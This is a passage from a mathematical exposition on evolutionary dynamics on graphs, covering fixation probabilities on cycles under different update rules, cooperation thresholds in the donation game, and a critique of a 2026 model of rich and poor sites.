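Most of the loss comes from this first stage. Kaveh and colleagues find that the loss is smaller when the mutant type starts with two members. With r = 2 on a large cycle, two adjacent mutants take over with probability 0.70, compared with 0.75 in a well-mixed population, so the loss is 7 per cent rather than the 20 per cent for a single mutant.

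The choice of rule also affects the fitness inferred from data. The stem cells at the base of an intestinal crypt, a small pit in the gut wall, compete roughly as if on a ring. Other researchers had fitted a birth-death model on a ring to measurements in mice, and Kaveh and colleagues repeat the analysis with both rules. If a mutant took over a large ring in 40 per cent of cases, for example, its fitness would be 1.67 under birth-death updating but 2 under death-birth updating.

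### The isothermal theorem

Under birth-death updating, a cycle has no effect on the fixation probability of a mutant with constant fitness. Let F be the total fitness. The block of mutants grows if a mutant at either end reproduces and its offspring replaces the neighbouring resident, which has probability 2 × r/F × 1/2 = r/F. It shrinks if one of the two adjacent residents reproduces and its offspring replaces a mutant, which has probability 1/F. A lone mutant reproduces with probability r/F, and its offspring replaces a resident on either side, so λ_1 is also r/F. The same reasoning covers a lone resident. The ratio of the probability of shrinking to that of growing is therefore always 1/r, which gives Moran's formula.

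This is a case of the isothermal theorem, which Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak published in *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (2005) for birth-death updating on any network. They define the temperature of a site as the sum of the probabilities that each other individual, when it reproduces, places its offspring there. Hot sites change hands often. By the theorem, if all sites have the same temperature, the fixation probability is the same as in a well-mixed population. A cycle meets this condition because each individual's two neighbours send it half of their offspring, which gives every site a temperature of 1.

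For any arrangement of mutants, the links out of their sites have the same total strength as the links into them, because the links out of each site sum to 1 and so do the links into it. Links between two mutants count towards both totals, so removing them leaves the links from mutants to residents with the same total strength as those from residents to mutants. Each mutant reproduces r times as often as a resident, so the number of mutants is r times as likely to rise as to fall.

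Keller and Uğurlu (2024), in *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs*, point out a gap in the original proof, which treats the number of mutants as a birth-death chain even though, on a general network, the chance that anything changes in a step can depend on where the mutants are. The block argument avoids this problem on a cycle. For the general case, Keller and Uğurlu use martingales, quantities whose expected value stays the same from one step to the next. If i is the number of mutants, r^(−i) is a martingale, because a change multiplies it by 1/r with probability r/(r + 1) and by r with probability 1/(r + 1), so the expected factor is 1. It starts at 1/r and ends at r^(−N) if the mutants take over or at 1 if they die out. Setting 1/r equal to ρ r^(−N) + 1 − ρ gives Moran's formula without assuming that the number of mutants is a birth-death chain.

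Many accounts also state the converse too broadly. *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* proves that if Moran's formula holds for every starting set of mutants, then all sites must have equal temperatures. *Amplifiers for the Moran Process* (2015) gives a three-site network with unequal temperatures where a single, randomly placed mutant still has Moran's fixation probability.

### How death-birth updating breaks the theorem

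The theorem requires selection to act when an individual is chosen from the whole population. Under birth-death updating, that individual is the parent. Under death-birth updating, it is the one that dies, but selection acts only afterwards, when two neighbours compete for the empty place. A lone mutant has only resident neighbours, so a resident always replaces it when it dies. Kaveh and colleagues show that the theorem holds for death-birth updating if mutants differ in their death rate and not in their birth rate. On a cycle, if mutants are d times as likely as residents to die, the probability of losing a mutant is d times that of gaining one, however many mutants there are.

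For mutants that differ in birth rate, the theorem still holds approximately when r is close to 1. *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* (Allen, Sample and colleagues, 2019) proves that, to first order in r − 1, all networks with equal temperatures have the same fixation probability as a well-mixed population under the same rule. To this order, the exact formula for a cycle becomes (1/N) × (1 + (N − 2)(r − 1)/2), the same as for the well-mixed population.

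Beyond first order, the cycle always lowers the fixation probability. Hindersin and Traulsen worked this out for a cycle of four, where

ρ = 2r²/(3r² + 2r + 3)

and the corresponding well-mixed value is 3r²/(4(r² + r + 1)). Subtracting the second from the first gives a fraction whose numerator is −r²(r − 1)², so the cycle has the lower value for every r except 1. They prove the same for every N of four or more.

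The reduction affects harmful mutations as well as useful ones. With N = 10, a mutant with r = 2 takes over with probability 0.400 on a cycle and 0.451 in a well-mixed population. For r = 1/2, the probabilities are 0.00156 and 0.00176. Both are 11 per cent lower on the cycle. The reductions are equal because the product of all the ratios is r^(−(N−2)) in both populations. This product determines the ratio between the fixation probabilities of mutants with fitness r and 1/r, so if the cycle lowers one, it must lower the other by the same factor. Allen, Sample and colleagues call such a network a reducer of fixation, since it makes the resident type harder to replace.

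If some steps follow death-birth updating and the rest follow birth-death updating, the fixation probability lies between its values under each rule alone. *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact formula for any mixture on a cycle. All ratios except the first and last remain 1/r, because each rule gives that value on its own.

A neutral mutant is as likely to take over a cycle as a well-mixed population, but the process is slower on a cycle because only events at the two edges of the mutant block change the number of mutants. *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* gives an average of N(N − 1)/2 steps until one type has taken over, under both rules. For N = 100 this is 4,950 steps, nearly ten times the 513 in a well-mixed population.

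### The five ratios for a game

Ohtsuki and Nowak add up an individual's payoffs from its two neighbours instead of averaging them. Four fitness values then cover every case:

α = 1 − w + 2w a_CC, for a cooperator between two cooperators

β = 1 − w + 2w a_CD, for a cooperator between two defectors

γ = 1 − w + 2w a_DC, for a defector between two cooperators

δ = 1 − w + 2w a_DD, for a defector between two defectors

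With one neighbour of each type, a cooperator has fitness (α + β)/2 and a defector has fitness (γ + δ)/2. As in the well-mixed population, all individuals play the game before one dies.

Each λ_i depends on what happens when a defector at the boundary dies, and each μ_i on what happens when a cooperator at the boundary dies. In both cases, we need the fitness of the empty site's two neighbors.

**One cooperator.** If one of the two defectors beside the cooperator dies, the cooperator, with fitness β, competes for the empty site with the defector on the other side of it, which has two defecting neighbours and fitness δ. So λ_1 = 2/N × β/(β + δ). If the cooperator dies, its two defecting neighbours compete for its site and no cooperators remain, so μ_1 = 1/N.

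**Two cooperators.** If a defector at the edge dies, a cooperator with one neighbour of each type competes with a defector of fitness δ, so λ_2 = 2/N × (α + β)/(α + β + 2δ). If a cooperator dies, the other cooperator competes with the defector at the edge. Both have one neighbour of each type, so μ_2 = 2/N × (γ + δ)/(α + β + γ + δ).

**With 3 to N − 3 cooperators**, the contest after a defector's death is unchanged. After a cooperator's death, the surviving cooperator beside the empty place now has two cooperating neighbours and fitness α, so μ_i = 2/N × (γ + δ)/(2α + γ + δ).

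When **two defectors are left** and one dies, the other competes with a cooperator, and both have one neighbour of each type. So λ_(N−2) = 2/N × (α + β)/(α + β + γ + δ). If a cooperator dies instead, the contest is the same as for a larger block of defectors.

When only one defector is left and it dies, a cooperator always replaces it, so λ_(N−1) = 1/N. If one of the two cooperators beside it dies instead, the defector, with fitness γ, competes for the empty site with the cooperator on the other side, which has fitness α, so μ_(N−1) = 2/N × γ/(α + γ).

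Dividing each μ_i by λ_i gives the five ratios:

| Cooperators i | q_i |
|---|---|
| 1 | (β + δ)/(2β) |
| 2 | (γ + δ)/(α + β) × (α + β + 2δ)/(α + β + γ + δ) |
| 3 to N − 3 | (γ + δ)/(α + β) × (α + β + 2δ)/(2α + γ + δ) |
| N − 2 | (γ + δ)/(α + β) × (α + β + γ + δ)/(2α + γ + δ) |
| N − 1 | 2γ/(α + γ) |

They hold for five or more individuals, and with exactly five the middle row is empty. Setting α = β = r and γ = δ = 1 recovers the ratios for constant fitness.

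### Six individuals and twenty

In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1, the fitness values are α = 1.3, β = 0.7, γ = 1.5 and δ = 0.9. For six individuals, each of the five cases occurs once.

| Cooperators i | q_i | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.143 | 1.143 |
| 2 | 1.036 | 1.184 |
| 3 | 0.912 | 1.080 |
| 4 | 1.056 | 1.141 |
| 5 | 1.071 | 1.222 |

Adding 1 to the products gives 6.770, so ρ_C = 1/6.770 = 0.148 and ρ_D = 1.222/6.770 = 0.181. The neutral value is 0.167, so selection still favours defectors, but only slightly. Payoffs on the cycle are sums over two neighbours, so for a fair comparison we double the average payoff in a well-mixed population of six. Under death-birth updating, the well-mixed population has ρ_C = 0.080 and ρ_D = 0.267.

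The middle ratio, 0.912, is the only one below 1. With twenty individuals, it applies from i = 3 to i = 17 and so appears fifteen times, while the other four still appear once each. The products fall from 1.184 at i = 2 to 0.297 at i = 17, and the last is 0.337. Their sum, including the initial 1, is 13.17. Hence ρ_C = 0.076 and ρ_D = 0.026, with a neutral value of 0.05, so the game favours cooperators among twenty individuals even though it favours defectors among six.

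### The threshold for cooperation

The table gives the total payoffs in the donation game for the four individuals nearest the edge of a large block. These payoffs show why the middle ratio can be below 1.

| | Cooperator one place behind | Cooperator at the edge | Defector at the edge | Defector one place behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2b − 2c | b − 2c | b | 0 |
| With b = 3, c = 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

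If the defector at the edge dies, the cooperator at the edge competes with the defector one place behind. If the cooperator at the edge dies, the cooperator one place behind competes with the defector at the edge. In both cases the cooperator earns b − 2c more than the defector. So if b > 2c, the cooperator is more likely to win, and the block of cooperators is more likely to grow than to shrink. This holds at any selection intensity for which every fitness is positive.

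The block must also pass through the stages at which either it or the remaining group of defectors has only one or two members. Under weak selection, we can add up the effects of all the stages. A cooperator wins a contest against a defector with probability about 1/2 + w/4 × (its lead in payoff). To first order, q_i is then 1 minus w/2 times the sum of the cooperator's leads in the two contests that can occur at i, counting the lead as zero where there is no contest.

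| Cooperators i | Lead if a defector dies | Lead if a cooperator dies | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2c | – | −2c |
| 2 | b − 2c | −2c | b − 4c |
| 3 to N − 3 | b − 2c | b − 2c | 2b − 4c |
| N − 2 | −2c | b − 2c | b − 4c |
| N − 1 | – | −2c | −2c |

The product of all the ratios is below 1, and ρ_C is above ρ_D, if the sums in the last column have a positive total. Since the middle row applies N − 5 times, the total is (2N − 8)b − (4N − 8)c. For N above 4, it is positive when

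b/c > 2 + 4/(N − 4)

The same condition decides whether ρ_C is above 1/N and ρ_D below it. For ρ_C, the sum at i has weight N − i, as in the well-mixed calculation. But the sums at i and N − i are equal, and their weights add up to N, so the weighted total is just N/2 times the plain one. This also gives the approximation

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + w × ((N − 4)b − (2N − 4)c)/(2N)

which is 0.150 for the six individuals and 0.080 for the twenty, close to the exact 0.148 and 0.076.

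The benefit must be more than 6 times the cost on a cycle of five, 4 times on a cycle of six and 2.25 times on a cycle of twenty. On a cycle of four, no benefit is large enough, because any two competitors have the same two partners. They receive the same gifts, and their payoffs differ only by the cost of cooperating. For large N the condition becomes b/c > 2, which matches the rule b/c > k that Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed for networks where everyone has k neighbours, with k = 2.

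With b = 3 and c = 1, the two sides of the weak-selection condition are equal at N = 8. For that N and w = 0.1, the five-case formula gives ρ_C = 0.121 and ρ_D = 0.123, both just below the neutral value of 0.125. From N = 9 onward, ρ_C is above the neutral value 1/N and ρ_D is below it.

### Why birth-death updating never favours cooperators

Under birth-death updating, a block of cooperators grows when a cooperator at its edge reproduces outwards and shrinks when the adjacent defector reproduces inwards. Only these two individuals can move that edge. Each has one cooperating neighbour, so the cooperator earns b − 2c and the defector earns b, a difference of 2c however large the benefit. The cooperator one place behind the edge has the highest payoff of all, but its offspring can only replace other cooperators.

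The ratios are (γ + δ)/(2β) for one cooperator, 2γ/(α + β) for N − 1 cooperators and (γ + δ)/(α + β) for any number in between. In the donation game, all of them are above 1 for any w > 0, so ρ_C < 1/N < ρ_D under strong selection as well as weak.

The two rules differ in whether competitors play with each other. Under birth-death updating, an individual's offspring replaces one of its neighbours. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, explain that helping a neighbour therefore makes it more likely to replace the helper. They prove that, under weak selection, every network with equal temperatures has the same condition for ρ_C to exceed ρ_D as a well-mixed population, and cooperators never meet it. Under death-birth updating, the two competitors are on opposite sides of the empty place, so on a cycle of four or more they aren't neighbours and a cooperator's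 gifts never go directly to its competitor.

Cooperators benefit from being next to each other only if the game is local as well as the competition. Ohtsuki and Nowak also studied a cycle on which individuals compete only with neighbours but play with the whole population. Under all three update rules, the weak-selection conditions are then the same as in a well-mixed population, including the one-third rule. Cooperators still form a block, but they no longer receive more gifts than defectors do.

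Lieberman and colleagues found an exception for birth-death updating on a one-way cycle, where offspring always go to the right. Suppose each individual's payoff comes only from the neighbour on its left. The cooperator at the right end of the block then earns a_CC, while the defector just left of the block, whose offspring can replace the cooperator at the left end, earns a_DD. In a large population with fitness equal to payoff, selection favours cooperators if a_CC is greater than a_DD, as it is in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

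### Imitation updating

Under imitation updating, an individual that reconsiders its strategy can also keep it, so three individuals compete for the site. For the donation game on a cycle of more than six individuals, Ohtsuki and Nowak find that weak selection favours cooperators if

b/c > 4 + 18/(N − 6)

The limit for large N is 4 instead of 2 because each update rule gives different weights to the payoffs of the four individuals near the edge of the block. Under weak selection, the block tends to grow if the cooperators' weighted payoffs add up to more than the defectors'.

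| Rule | Weight at the edge | Weight one place behind | Condition for large N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 1 | 0 | b − 2c > b, never true |
| Death-birth | 1 | 1 | b/c > 2 |
| Imitation | 3 | 1 | b/c > 4 |

An individual at the edge now competes both for its own site and for the site across the edge. This gives more weight to the edge, where defectors do better, but the cooperators one place behind it still have some influence.

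Applying each rule's exact ratios to the game with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1 gives the following fixation probabilities.

| Rule | ρ_C, N = 6 | ρ_D, N = 6 | ρ_C, N = 20 | ρ_D, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 0.148 | 0.181 | 0.076 | 0.026 |
| Imitation | 0.086 | 0.266 | 0.016 | 0.116 |
| Birth-death | 0.068 | 0.303 | 0.004 | 0.205 |
| Neutral | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

A larger population helps cooperators only under death-birth updating. Under the other two rules, the middle ratio is above 1 (1.063 for imitation and 1.2 for birth-death), so every additional individual makes it harder for cooperators to take over.

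Even occasional birth-death steps raise the threshold. Suppose each step follows death-birth updating with probability p and birth-death updating otherwise. On a large cycle, the condition of Zukewich and colleagues, restated by Brewster and colleagues, becomes b/c > 2/p. When p = 1/2, the benefit must be more than four times the cost.

### Other games and stronger selection

For a general game under death-birth updating, the middle ratio decides the outcome on a large cycle because it appears N − 5 times. Multiplying out and cancelling shows that it is below 1 when

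α(α + β) > δ(γ + δ)

If so, ρ_C approaches a positive number as N grows and ρ_D shrinks exponentially. With fitness equal to payoff, w = 1, this becomes Ohtsuki and Nowak's condition for strong selection:

a_CC(a_CC + a_CD) > a_DD(a_DC + a_DD)

Under weak selection, it becomes 3a_CC + a_CD > a_DC + 3a_DD.

The donation game can't be used with w = 1, so Ohtsuki and Nowak use another Prisoner's Dilemma, with a_CC = 10, a_CD = 1, a_DC = 11 and a_DD = 2. This is the donation game with b = 9 and c = 1, with 2 added to every payoff. It meets the strong-selection condition, since 10 × 11 = 110 is more than 2 × 13 = 26, and the weak-selection condition, since 31 is more than 17. On a cycle of twenty with w = 1, the five-case formula gives ρ_C = 0.204, four times the neutral value, and ρ_D is about 0.00002. Under birth-death updating, ρ_C is 0.001 and ρ_D is 0.24.

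Imitation updating also favours cooperators in this game on a large cycle, but at w = 1 this requires N ≥ 23. At N = 20, the exact ρ_C is 0.045, just below the neutral value 1/N = 0.05. As N grows, ρ_C hardly changes while 1/N falls.

The same conditions apply to coordination games, where players choose between a strategy C, which has the higher payoff when everyone adopts it, and a strategy D, which is safer against an unknown partner. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's example, a_CC = 10, a_CD = 1, a_DC = 9 and a_DD = 3. D is risk-dominant because 9 + 3 is more than 10 + 1, so it has the higher fixation probability in a large well-mixed population and on a large cycle under birth-death updating. Death-birth and imitation updating on a large cycle favour C, which gives each player 10 when everyone adopts it, compared with 3 when everyone adopts D.

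Selection can be stronger than at w = 1 if fitness is e^(w × payoff). *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* uses this form and finds that, in the limit of large w, a lone mutant can't spread if it earns less from a resident than residents earn from each other. This condition holds for a cooperator in any Prisoner's Dilemma. In the game with payoffs 10, 1, 11 and 2, a lone cooperator earns 2 in total and the defector it competes with earns 4, so the cooperator wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(2w)), or about 1 in 22,000 at w = 5. A lone defector easily spreads to a second site, but then a defector earning 13 must compete with a cooperator earning 20. Both fixation probabilities therefore tend to zero as w grows, with ρ_D falling faster. On a cycle of six or more individuals, selection still favours C over D in this limit, but it opposes the fixation of either.

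## A cycle with rich and poor sites

So far, cooperators have provided the same benefit at every site on the cycle. Kargaran, Kaveh and Chatterjee drop this assumption in *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes* (2026). Half of the sites are permanently rich and half are permanently poor. A cooperator on a rich site gives each neighbour b_r = b_ave + σ, while a cooperator on a poor site gives b_p = b_ave − σ. Both incur a cost c per neighbour. The largest allowed σ is b_ave, at which cooperators on poor sites incur the cost but give nothing. One real case the model is meant to represent is *Pseudomonas* bacteria, which secrete iron-binding molecules that neighbouring cells can use. The value of these molecules depends on the local iron supply.

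In the 2026 model, the game matters more on the rich sites. *Environmental Evolutionary Graph Theory* had proposed adding games to networks with good and poor sites, but suggested that the game would matter more on the poor ones.

In the two extreme layouts, rich and poor sites either alternate around the cycle or form two separate halves. For alternating sites, Kargaran and colleagues put death-birth ratios q_i into the product formula and describe the result as exact. It is exact only if the number of cooperators alone determines the probabilities of the next step.

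### Contests on an alternating cycle

Each of the two competitors for an empty site has two partners: the individual that died and an individual two places away from the empty site. On an alternating cycle, these partners' sites are all of the same quality. The odds in a contest for a rich site are therefore the same as on a cycle where every gift is worth b_r, and the odds for a poor site are the same as on one where every gift is worth b_p.

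With no cooperating neighbours, a cooperator still has fitness β = 1 − w − 2wc and a defector δ = 1 − w. For contests over a rich site, the other fitness values are

ε_r = 1 − w + w(b_r − 2c), for a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour

ζ_r = 1 − w + w b_r, for a defector with one cooperating neighbour

α_r = 1 − w + 2w(b_r − c), for a cooperator with two

γ_r = 1 − w + 2w b_r, for a defector with two

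Replacing b_r with b_p gives the values for a poor site. Four kinds of contest can occur once the block has at least two cooperators:

e_r = ε_r/(ε_r + δ), the chance that a cooperator wins a rich site just outside the block

z_r = ζ_r/(ζ_r + α_r), the chance that a defector wins a rich site at the edge of the block

h_r = ζ_r/(ζ_r + ε_r), the defector's chance if both competitors have one cooperating neighbour

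g_r = γ_r/(γ_r + α_r), the last defector's chance of winning a rich site beside it

A block of even length has one rich end and one poor end. The site just beyond the rich end is poor, and the site just beyond the poor end is rich. Each of these four sites loses its occupant with probability 1/N per step, so away from the extremes

λ_i = (e_r + e_p)/N and μ_i = (z_r + z_p)/N

Kargaran and colleagues use the same averages for every length, odd or even. Rederiving their ratios gives the following table.

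| Cooperators i | q_i |
|---|---|
| 1 | (β + δ)/(2β) |
| 2 | (h_r + h_p)/(e_r + e_p) |
| 3 to N − 3 | (z_r + z_p)/(e_r + e_p) |
| N − 2 | (z_r + z_p)/(2 − h_r − h_p) |
| N − 1 | g_r + g_p |

In the printed supplement, one numerator in the row for N − 2 contains a defector's fitness instead of a cooperator's. This must be a misprint, because with σ = 0 the printed row does not reduce to the ratio that Ohtsuki and Nowak derived for equal sites, while the row given above does. The supplement's product formula also uses i as the index of both the sum and the product.

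### Blocks of odd length

A block of three can occupy two rich sites with a poor one between them, or two poor sites with a rich one between them. In the first case both ends are rich and both sites just outside are poor, so the ratio of the chance of shrinking to the chance of growing is z_r/e_p. In the second case it is z_p/e_r. The same two ratios occur for every odd length up to N − 3, so the count alone doesn't determine the ratio and the formula isn't exact.

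The two kinds of odd block aren't equally common, so averaging over them introduces an error. If b_ave is well above 2c, a block of even length is more likely to gain the neighboring rich site than the neighboring poor one, and more likely to lose its poor end than its rich end. Both of the more likely changes produce an odd block with two rich ends.

We can remove the problem by recording the chain only at even lengths. Suppose that an even block grows onto the rich site, which has probability e_r/N. It now has two rich ends, and its next change is another gain with probability e_p/(e_p + z_r). If it grows onto the poor site first, with probability e_p/N, the next change is a gain with probability e_r/(e_r + z_p). Let

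K = 1/(e_p + z_r) + 1/(e_r + z_p)

The chance of moving up by two in this way is then e_r e_p K/N. The same steps for losses give z_r z_p K/N, so K cancels and the two-step ratio is

s = z_r z_p/(e_r e_p)

The averaged formula has ((z_r + z_p)/(e_r + e_p))² in its place, which replaces each product with the square of an average. For any two numbers, the square of their average is their product plus a quarter of their squared difference. Here, e_r − e_p is about wσ/2 and z_r − z_p is about −wσ/2, so the squared differences in the numerator and denominator nearly cancel. The two expressions therefore differ only in terms of order w³ and higher.

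Even lengths form a birth-death chain, so the method of differences still gives an exact fixation probability. With H = h_r + h_p and

F = (1 − h_r)/(1 + 2g_r) + (1 − h_p)/(1 + 2g_p)

the result for any even N of six or more is

1/ρ_C = 1 + q_1 + q_1 H/(e_r e_p K) × (1 + s + … + s^(N/2−3)) + q_1 H s^(N/2−2)/F

It doesn't matter whether the first cooperator is on a rich site or a poor one, because a lone cooperator receives no gifts and its first gain always produces a block with one site of each kind.

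### How large is the error?

When c = 0.125, b_ave = 2.5, σ = 2.5, w = 0.01 and N = 100, heterogeneity is the strongest possible, with gifts of 5 from rich sites and nothing from poor ones. The winning chances are then e_r = 0.51171, e_p = 0.49937, z_r = 0.48884 and z_p = 0.50063.

| | Two-step ratio | ρ_C |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating sites, exact | 0.957711 | 0.023356 |
| Alternating sites, averaged formula | 0.957705 | 0.023359 |
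| Equal sites | 0.956579 | 0.023788 |

The averaged formula overstates ρ_C by about 0.01 per cent. This error is negligible for the study's purpose, because alternating sites lower ρ_C by 1.8 per cent. Simulation could hardly have revealed the error, since even with 10^8 runs the sampling error in ρ_C is about 0.07 per cent, six times the error in the formula.

The averaged formula's error becomes visible at stronger selection. For the earlier game with b_ave = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1 on a cycle of twenty, now with σ = 3, the exact fixation probability is 0.0474. The averaged formula gives 0.0488, which is 3 per cent too high. An odd block with two rich ends now has a ratio of 1.008 and tends to shrink, while one with two poor ends has a ratio of 0.952 and tends to grow.

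### What the simulations found

Kargaran and colleagues simulated a cycle of 100 sites and a 10 × 10 square lattice whose opposite edges are joined, with 10^7 to 10^8 runs for each setting. They report that, at full heterogeneity, alternating rich and poor sites lowers the fixation probability by about 5 per cent on both networks, while grouping them into separate halves raises it by about 8 per cent on the cycle and 4 per cent on the lattice.

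A difference in the benefit-to-cost ratio can explain why the 5 per cent is larger than the 1.8 per cent in the table above. Sampling error, at 0.2 per cent or less, is too small to explain it. With w = 0.01 and σ = b_ave as before, the averaged formula gives a reduction of 1.8 per cent at b_ave/c = 20, 4.1 per cent at 40 and 5.0 per cent at 50. The reported percentages summarise figures that cover a range of ratios, so they don't give the effect at any single ratio. In the supplement's comparison at w = 0.01, formula and simulation agree closely when σ varies at a fixed ratio.

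Alternation hurts cooperators because extra benefit has diminishing returns. An individual's chance of winning a site depends on its share of the two competitors' total fitness, and each additional unit of benefit adds less to that share than the one before. With equal sites, a cooperator wins a site outside the block with probability 0.50562. On the alternating cycle, this probability rises by 0.00610 for a rich site but falls by 0.00625 for a poor one.

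### Why the threshold stays where it was

For small w, s equals 1 − 2w(b_ave − 2c) plus terms in w² and higher powers. The heterogeneity σ first appears in the second-order term 2w²σ². To first order, therefore, the losses on poor sites cancel the gains on rich ones, and in a large population weak selection favours cooperators if b_ave/c > 2, as on a cycle with equal sites.

A more general argument covers every layout of rich and poor sites. McAvoy and Allen show in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* that the first-order change in a fixation probability is a weighted sum of payoffs, with weights that come from the neutral process. The neutral process does not depend on which sites are rich. If the first cooperator appears at a random position, rotating the cycle leaves this process unchanged, so a gift from one site has the same weight as an equal gift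 from any other. The first-order change therefore depends on the benefits only through their total, N b_ave. This means the finite-population condition of Ohtsuki and Nowak also holds with b_ave in place of b, and for N = 100 the threshold is 2.04. The same reasoning applies to the lattice, because its sites are also all equivalent.

The simulations add little to the algebra as evidence that the threshold on the cycle doesn't move. Kargaran and colleagues point to the simulations at b_ave/c = 1, where the fixation probability hardly changes with σ. But that ratio is not the threshold, and σ can't exceed c there, so any effect of order w²σ² would be too small to see.

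The algebra also holds only for weak selection. In the game on a cycle of twenty sites with w = 0.1, the average benefit is three times the cost, well above the threshold of 2.25.

| N = 20, w = 0.1 | ρ_C | ρ_D | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sites | 0.076 | 0.026 | 0.050 |
| Alternating sites, exact | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.050 |

Without changing the average benefit, alternation has turned a game that favours cooperators into one that favours defectors. (Here ρ_D is an average, since a lone defector does slightly better on a rich site than on a poor one.)

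### Separate halves

If the rich sites form one half of the cycle and the poor sites the other, the fixation probability depends on the position of the block as well as its length. A block of ten in the middle of the rich half has a quite different chance of fixation from a block of ten in the poor half. An exact calculation therefore needs one unknown for each combination of length and position, about N² in all.

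Kargaran and colleagues avoid this by imagining two cycles of N individuals, one with only rich sites and one with only poor sites. They apply the equal-sites formula to each and average the two fixation probabilities. With b_ave = 2.5 and w = 0.01, the fixation probability is 0.0423 on the rich cycle and 0.0088 on the poor one. The average, 0.0255, is 7 per cent above the value for equal sites, close to the increase of about 8 per cent found in simulations.

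The approximation makes two opposite errors. It overstates the chances of a block that starts in the rich half, because it does not account for the block eventually having to cross the poor half. It also omits the help that a block starting in the poor half gets if it reaches the rich half, and so understates that block's chances. The study claims only that the approximation captures the qualitative trend. The approximation still gives the correct threshold, because the first-order effect of a gift is proportional to its size, so averaging over the two cycles leaves only b_ave.

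Starting in a good region doesn't always make up for having to cross a bad one. *The effect of the fitness gradient on fixation probability* (Svoboda, Nemati and colleagues, 2026) studies a line on which a mutant's fitness rises steadily from 1 − s at one end to 1 + s at the other, while residents have fitness 1 everywhere. Here s is a slope, unrelated to the ratio above. The paper uses birth-death updating and solves about N² equations. Gradients between 1/N and roughly 1/√N raise the fixation probability from about 1/N to the order of s. Much steeper gradients push it far below 1/N, because the disadvantage at the bad end outweighs the advantage at the good end. With 33 individuals, the fixation probability peaks near s = 0.4 and drops below the neutral value near s = 0.6.

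### Can one number describe a layout?

For layouts between the two extremes, Kargaran and colleagues propose a spatial correlation index. Each site has the value +1 if it is rich and −1 if it is poor. They multiply the values of each pair of sites, divide the product by the square root of the distance between the two sites, and sum over all pairs. The index is high when similar sites cluster and low when rich and poor sites alternate.

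They tested the index on 150 random layouts at b_ave/c = 20 and full heterogeneity. The fixation probability rose almost linearly with the index, about half as steeply on the lattice as on the cycle. Slightly mixed layouts behaved like separate halves, and thoroughly mixed ones behaved more like alternating sites. A straight line fitted to the random layouts also predicted the result for separate halves, but it missed the alternating and periodic layouts, so the claim that the index predicts fixation across arbitrary landscapes is too strong.

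An index of this kind can be expected to work under weak selection because the first-order effect doesn't depend on the layout and the second-order effect contains products of at most two benefits. Since there are as many rich sites as poor ones and all positions on a cycle are equivalent, the part that depends on the layout is w²σ² times a sum over pairs of sites, with each pair weighted only by the distance between them. The index has this form, but its weight, one over the square root of the distance, was chosen rather than derived. Random layouts differ mainly in how strongly they cluster, so many choices of weight would rank them in much the same order. Periodic layouts have strong correlations at particular distances, so a wrong weight at those distances affects their ranking more.

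### Long coexistence

The layout has a much larger effect on how long fixation takes. In a second set of simulations, Kargaran and colleagues started with cooperators on 10 per cent of the sites, chosen at random, and followed 100 runs for up to 10^9 steps. They averaged over the runs in which cooperators survived. With b_ave = 2.5 and σ = 2.5, both layouts reached full cooperation on a cycle of 1,000. On a cycle of 2,000, the alternating layout usually reached it within the time limit, but separate halves often did not. With 5,000 or 10,000 individuals, separate halves settled into a mixture with cooperators on about half of the sites. The contrast was the same on large lattices, where the alternating layout typically reached full cooperation within 4 × 10^7 steps.

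The equal-sites ratios explain the mixture. The ratio at the edge of a block is 0.955 well inside the rich half, where cooperators advance, and 1.0025 well inside the poor half, where they retreat. The edges of the block therefore tend to stay near the two borders between rich and poor. To take over a cycle of 10,000, cooperators must win 5,000 poor sites against this slight disadvantage, and the product of that many ratios is about 300,000, compared with only 3.5 for a cycle of 1,000.

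Cooperators are far less likely still to lose the rich half, since the corresponding product for a retreat across 5,000 rich sites is about 10^99. Once they hold the rich half, they will almost certainly reach fixation. The poor half delays fixation but hardly affects its probability.

This trap exists only if b_p is below 2c, because otherwise cooperators advance in both halves. At b_ave/c = 8, σ must exceed 75 per cent of its maximum, and at b_ave/c = 16 it must exceed 87.5 per cent. This is consistent with the simulations, where mixtures persisted at such ratios only when heterogeneity was large.

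The largest simulations are weaker evidence for a trap than they seem. In a population of 10,000, 10^9 steps amount to 100,000 generations, in which even an unbiased edge would typically wander only about 300 sites. Each of the two edges has 2,500 poor sites to cross, so the population would still be mixed even if there were no trap. The cycle of 2,000 is a fairer test because each edge has only 500 poor sites to cross, and an unbiased edge would typically wander about 700 in the time available.

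*Coexistence times in the Moran process with environmental heterogeneity* (Svoboda, Tkadlec and colleagues, 2023) proves results for a simpler model, in which two types have constant fitness under birth-death updating and each has the same advantage on its own half of the sites. If the sites alternate, one type takes over within a time of order N³. If the halves are separate, each type keeps a majority in its own half for a time that grows exponentially with N. In simulations, alternating blocks of four sites also led to fast fixation, although most offspring then stay on the kind of site that suits them. Random layouts usually allow long coexistence, because a long cycle contains stretches that happen to favour one type. The paper leaves open whether the same theorems hold under death-birth updating.

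## Networks on which counting cooperators is not enough

A star has one individual at the centre and n others, called leaves, whose only neighbour is the centre. As on the line of three individuals, which is a star with two leaves, the number of mutants alone doesn't determine the chances of the next step. Because the leaves are interchangeable, those chances depend only on the number of mutant leaves and the type of the individual at the centre, so the process has 2(n + 1) states.

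### An exact answer for the star

Under death-birth updating, the centre's offspring always replaces a leaf that dies, regardless of fitness. When there are i mutant leaves, their number rises with probability (n − i)/N if the centre is a mutant, or falls with probability i/N if the centre is a resident, and otherwise stays the same. Selection acts only when the centre dies, which happens with probability 1/N. The leaves then compete to replace it, and a mutant wins with probability ir/(ir + n − i).

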